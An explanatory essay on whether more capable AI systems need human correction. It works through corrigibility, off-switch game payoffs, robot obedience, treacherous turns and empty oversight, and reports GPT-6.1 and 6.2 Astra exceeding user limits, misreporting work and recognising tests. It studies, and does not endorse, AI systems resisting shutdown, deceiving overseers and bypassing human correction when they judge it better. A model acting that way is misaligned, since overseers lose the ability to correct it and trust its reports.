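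These preferences can't settle what a hospital should do. The researchers told people how accurate the machine was, but not how many patients would be harmed after clinicians acted on its output. Someone who chose the opaque system to save lives should change their mind if the readable one leads to fewer deaths in use. A majority can also vote for a risk that falls mainly on other people. If a program is accurate overall but often fails patients with a rare disorder, the support of 33 out of 36 people doesn't make it fair to those patients.

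Preferences matter more when people choose for themselves. A patient may refuse an operation that would probably help her, so presumably she may also accept a slightly higher risk for a system that she and her doctor can question. A hospital that makes this choice for everyone imposes the risk on patients who would prefer the most accurate system, and it owes them a better reason than other people's preferences.

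## Does the answer change when the system is more capable than its operators?

A patient who chooses a system that she and her doctor can question assumes that the doctor's objections are useful and that the system will accept them. Both assumptions get weaker as systems become more capable. A system that is right far more often than the doctor will usually be right when they disagree. If it can also plan and act without supervision, it may have a reason to avoid correction and the means to do so.

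### Why a system might avoid correction

A dosing program does nothing to stop a nurse from overruling it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, considered future systems that pursue goals and can foresee that people may stop them. They call such a system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it. At a minimum, it must:

- tolerate, and preferably help with, attempts to change it or turn it off
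- not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers
- repair safety measures that break, or at least tell the programmers about them
- preserve people's ability to correct it and any new systems it builds.

A system could fail these requirements without a survival instinct. Suppose a hospital gives a system the goal of shortening waiting times, then decides to change the goal to reducing deaths. Waiting times will be longer if the system stops trying to shorten them, so its current goal gives it a reason to prevent the change, even if it has worked out that the hospital wanted fewer deaths all along.

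Soares and colleagues argue that almost any goal gives a system a reason to resist correction. They also doubt that programmers can solve this by penalising deception, because the system would still gain from any deception the penalty failed to cover. They compare such a fix to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread, instead of changing the design that burns it.

Another obvious remedy is to reward the system for shutting down when someone presses a button, but the size of the reward is hard to get right. Suppose ordinary work is worth 100 points to the system, shutting down is worth 60, and there is a 20% chance that someone will press the button. If the system leaves the button alone, it can expect 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 = 92 points. If it could give up five points to ensure that nobody pressed the button, it would get 95, so it has a reason to interfere. If shutting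 down is worth 140 points instead, the system can expect 108 by leaving the button alone, but 135 by giving up five points to ensure that someone presses it. Soares and colleagues consider this potentially very dangerous, since a system might do harm to make people shut it down.

Giving the system 100 points whether or not the button is pressed removes both reasons to interfere. But the system then also gains nothing by repairing a broken button, so it would not meet the requirement to look after safety measures. Soares and colleagues found no design that met all their requirements. Researchers are still working on the problem, and Nayebi (2026) starts from a paraphrase of those requirements.

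This argument concerns idealised systems that always choose whatever scores highest by a fixed goal. Language models don't obviously have such a goal. Soares and colleagues also acknowledged in 2015 that programmers could stop any existing system and change it as they liked. The argument applies to a real system only to the extent that the system consistently pursues a goal and can interfere with its own correction.

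### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes a different reason for a machine to accept correction, namely that it doesn't know exactly what people want. In the game, a machine tries to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

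Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1, and switching off is worth nothing. If the machine acts at once, the average result is

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4

If it waits, and the person always knows whether the action is good, she allows the good actions and stops the bad ones:

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

Waiting is worth five points more because her decision gives the machine information it lacks. If the switch instead went off at random half the time, waiting would be worth only two points. A machine that treated people's decisions as random would therefore have a reason to disable the switch.

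Real overseers make mistakes. Suppose the person is wrong with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 10 − 0.1 × ε × 50 = 9 − 14ε

Waiting is worth more than 4 only if ε, the chance that she is wrong, is below 5/14, or about 36%. It is worth 6.2 if she is wrong 20% of the time, but only 3.4 if she is wrong 40% of the time, in which case the machine would serve her better by not asking.

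The formula for residual risk involves much the same comparison, but in the off-switch game the machine makes it and acts on the result.

The more reliable the machine is, the fewer mistakes its overseer can make before waiting for her does more harm than good. The table keeps the values at +10 and −50 and varies how often the action is harmful.

| Chance that the action is harmful | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect overseer | Waiting pays if the overseer is wrong less than |
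|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 9 | 36% of the time |
| 1% | 9.4 | 9.9 | 4.8% of the time |
| 0.1% | 9.94 | 9.99 | 0.5% of the time |

An overseer who is wrong 10% of the time greatly helps the least reliable machine and hinders the other two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. In their view, a responsible designer would not put an off switch within the child's reach.

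A single error rate may be unfair to adults, who might be more careful when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also model an overseer who allows an action worth U with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means a less reliable person. With β at 10, she stops about 27% of the actions worth +10 but allows fewer than 1% of those worth −50. Waiting for her is worth about 6.5, well above the 4 points from acting at once. But people don't always make their mistakes where they matter least. In the intensive care experiment, nurses who saw misleading predictions mistook emergencies for non-emergencies.

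### A machine that is confident and wrong

A machine deciding whether to wait for its overseer has to rely on its own estimate of the chance of harm. Suppose it puts that chance at 1% when the true figure is 10%, and its overseer is wrong 10% of the time. The machine calculates that acting at once is worth 9.4 and waiting is worth about 8.9, so it acts. At the true 10% risk, acting is worth 4 and waiting is worth 7.6. The person ends up 3.6 points worse off on average because the overconfident machine bypasses someone who would have stopped most of the harmful actions.

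Programmers can't solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains that a machine that is too uncertain would have a strong reason to ask permission but would be too inefficient to be useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows when the machine has more possible actions, so it may be harder to give a machine a reason to accept oversight when its decisions are complex.

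The machine still needs some uncertainty about what the person wants. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the person isn't fully rational, a machine that is certain what she wants will disable its off switch. But uncertainty isn't enough if it's about the wrong thing. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes cases where the machine has no reason to follow shutdown commands because programmers made errors in specifying what it should value.

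Soares and colleagues had already given an extreme example. Programmers tell a machine to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction, and expect to correct any alarming behaviour by expressing dissatisfaction. The machine is uncertain whether opiates or stimulants make people more satisfied, so it has an incentive to find out. But it has no incentive to let anyone turn it off to stop the drugging, because it has no uncertainty about whether satisfaction was the right goal.

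### When obedience does harm

People also give machines orders, which can be mistaken. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compared a robot that always follows the latest order with one that uses all of a person's past orders to estimate what she wants. They proved that, with an accurate model of the person, the best robot of the second kind does at least as well on average as the obedient one. Unless the person always gives the best order, it does better, but only by sometimes disobeying her.

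In an invented example, a doctor chooses between two painkillers, A and B. A is better for every patient, but one time in five she orders B by mistake because she is tired. A program that follows every order gives 20% of patients the wrong drug. A program that has seen hundreds of her orders could infer that she wants A and give everyone A, even when she orders B.

Suppose instead that all her orders were correct, because one patient in five has weak kidneys and needs B. If the program has no information about kidneys, its data look the same, with 80% of orders for A and 20% for B in no pattern it can detect. It will again give everyone A, and 20% of patients will get the wrong drug because it disobeyed, while the obedient program would make no mistakes.

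Milli and colleagues found the same problem in simulations. Robots whose models left out something the person cared about obeyed less often than they should have, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than those that always obeyed. The researchers therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

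They also suggest a way for a robot to detect that its model is incomplete. The robot obeys its first ten orders, say, and checks whether its model can explain each one separately. If it often can't, the model is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying. This check would not have helped the patients with weak kidneys, because a simple preference for B would explain any single order for B.

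A readable program might have helped the doctor and the developers. If it told her that it was treating her order for B as a mistake, she could explain that she ordered B because of the patient's kidneys, and the developers could add kidney function to the model. An opaque program that reported every disobeyed order would also let her object, but neither she nor the developers would know why it had disobeyed.

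Milli and colleagues think machines should eventually decide for themselves when to obey. But for now they want machines to err on the side of obedience, because a machine's model of human preferences almost certainly contains mistakes.

### Random errors and wrong aims

Whether a more capable system needs more or less human correction depends largely on why it fails. If its errors are random slips, it makes fewer of them as it becomes more capable, so its operators have less to correct. The operators' own mistakes don't become rarer at the same rate, so at some point their overrides do more harm than good, as in the off-switch game.

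If the system has the wrong aim, greater capability makes it more dangerous. Suppose a hospital rewards a system for reducing the number of deaths recorded on its wards. A weak system might only recommend closer monitoring. A stronger one might discover that sending dying patients home reduces the number faster. If it could predict perfectly which patients were about to die, it would do more harm, because it could send all of them home.

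The asthma pattern in the pneumonia project was a real but less dramatic case. A model that learned the recorded outcomes more accurately would also have learned the misleading pattern better.

Tests can miss a wrong aim because a system may produce the right output for a reason that won't hold elsewhere. Soares and colleagues recount an experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a program that imitates evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One design used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. It produced the signal the test required, but would presumably have stopped working in a room without computers. An engineer who understood the circuit could have predicted this, but measuring the signal alone would have given no reason to test the circuit in another room.

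Testing is even weaker if a system behaves differently when tested. Soares and colleagues mention that a system with the wrong aim might do what its programmers want only until it is powerful enough to avoid correction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a "treacherous turn". Before the turn, the system would get the same test results as a safe one.

Suppose engineers think there is an 80% chance that a system is sound, a 15% chance that it has a fault that testing would reveal, and a 5% chance that it has a wrong aim that testing would not reveal. If it passes every test, it must either be sound or have a wrong aim, so the chance of a wrong aim rises to 5 in 85, or 5.9%. Passing more tests of the same kind would not change that figure.

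Now suppose the engineers examine how the system works, using a method that would reveal a wrong aim half the time if there were one. If they find nothing, the chance of a wrong aim falls to about 3%. This is probably the best argument for readability in very capable systems, because specialists could spend months on the examination before anyone used the system, rather than relying on an operator to catch an error in a few seconds.

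The argument depends on how often the method would reveal a wrong aim. If that rate were only 5%, finding nothing would lower the chance of a wrong aim from 5.9% to 5.6%. Nobody knows the rate for the most capable language models. Researchers can trace only simple behaviour in much smaller ones, and a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its actions.

People who disagree about whether humans should be able to override a system may disagree because they differ on how likely it is to have the wrong aim. Suppose the override causes ten extra deaths a year, and a system with the wrong aim would kill 10,000 people if nobody could stop it. If the override always worked, it would save lives overall as long as the chance of such a disaster was above one in 1,000 a year. Someone who puts the chance at one in 100 should keep the override, and someone who puts it at one in 100,000 should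 remove it. A record of the system's ordinary mistakes would do little to settle which estimate is right.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits that users set, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. In some tests it also did not accurately report what it had done, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Greater capability doesn't always have this effect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in one test the model never went beyond its authorised target, while its less capable predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its public version.

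OpenAI found the problem by testing how GPT-6.1 Astra behaved, so tests can reveal at least some failures of this kind, but they may become less informative. GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was in a test, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). It was also more likely to leave obstacles it had met out of its reports on its work. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that it otherwise did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but thinks such tests will become more misleading over time.

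### Overseers who no longer understand the work

Even if researchers could make a very capable system's reasoning readable, operators would need to understand the task well enough to judge that reasoning. In the position paper *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*, Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue that people lose this understanding as they delegate more work to AI. They propose a "cognitive integrity threshold", the least understanding a person must keep for her oversight to be meaningful. They use the term "empty oversight" for what happens below the threshold, where she can still approve or reject what the AI does but can't work out what has gone wrong or how to recover.

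Operators may lose the ability to catch a system's mistakes because they stop working out solutions and only judge whether finished ones look right. A doctor who draws up her own list of possible diagnoses has to decide which evidence matters and what is missing. If an AI gives her a fluent summary instead, she may stop checking as soon as it sounds right. This makes little difference while the AI is working well, but in an unusual case she may need to find out which of its assumptions has failed, and she will have had little practice at that.

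A more accurate AI doesn't remove this danger, because rarer failures give people fewer chances to learn from them. Similarly, in Gan and Gan's model of an organisation with an automatic checker, the staff who had used the best checker caught the fewest errors when it first failed.

Lin and colleagues want doctors to be able to list plausible diagnoses, notice contradictions and recognise when to escalate a case, but don't expect them to diagnose every patient without AI. They distinguish a lack of these abilities from automation bias. A doctor who distrusts the AI and checks everything it writes may still not know enough to see what is wrong.

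If a system is readable only when a trained operator can follow it, it can become opaque without any change to its software because its operators have forgotten how to do the work. Similarly, Lin and colleagues point out that someone who can read an explanation but could not have reached it herself under pressure may be unable to tell when it is wrong.

The paper has no measurements of its own and doesn't establish the threshold for any job. Its claim that oversight tends to collapse suddenly rather than decline gradually needs more evidence. The difference matters because a hospital that measured how often its staff caught errors could notice a gradual decline and arrange more training, but might not notice a sudden collapse until an emergency.

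If overseers lost skill, their corrections would be even less useful against random errors. Suppose that over several years the machine in the off-switch game improves until 1% of its actions are harmful instead of 10%, while its overseer gets out of practice and is wrong 20% of the time instead of 10%. At first, waiting for her decision yields 7.6 points per action, against 4 for acting at once. By the end, waiting yields 7.8 and acting at once yields 9.4, so her oversight lowers the result by about 1.6 points per action. If the machine's aims later turned out to be wrong, she would also be less able to recognise the problem than she was at the start.

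### Can AI help people keep up?

An AI assistant could explain another system's reasoning or break a hard judgement into easier ones. Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help like this and found that people corrected fewer of the AI's errors with the help than without it. Whether the help was still worthwhile depends on which kind of error matters more.

Gemini answered about 63.4% of the questions correctly. If people without help had always had the final word, they would have corrected Gemini on 13.2% of the questions and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 14.2%, lowering accuracy by about one percentage point. With Gemini's help, those shares fell to about 8% and 7%, so giving people the final word would have raised accuracy by about one point, a small improvement if the aim is to reduce ordinary mistakes.

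If the danger is that the AI has the wrong aim, the share of its errors that people correct matters more. That share was about 40% lower when people had Gemini's help. The study can't establish that the help caused the drop, but if it did, it made people much less useful as an independent check.

The effect also varied widely by topic. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness. But accuracy fell by 6.2 points when Sonnet suggested answers to questions about whether a model was being deceptive, which are closer to what the overseer of a system with wrong aims would have to judge. Sonnet's suggestions also lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on one set of factual questions, perhaps partly because Sonnet could not search for information while helping.

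A person who relies on one AI to explain another's answer may lose some of the independence that made her judgement useful, even though the second AI did not produce that answer. The correlation between Sonnet's errors and Gemini's was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people's errors and a model's (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match).

An organisation could check whether its staff depend on an AI assistant to notice errors by withholding the assistant's help on a sample of cases where the organisation already knows the right answer. If staff catch many errors with the help and few without it, they are depending on the assistant and would struggle to notice when the assistant itself had failed.
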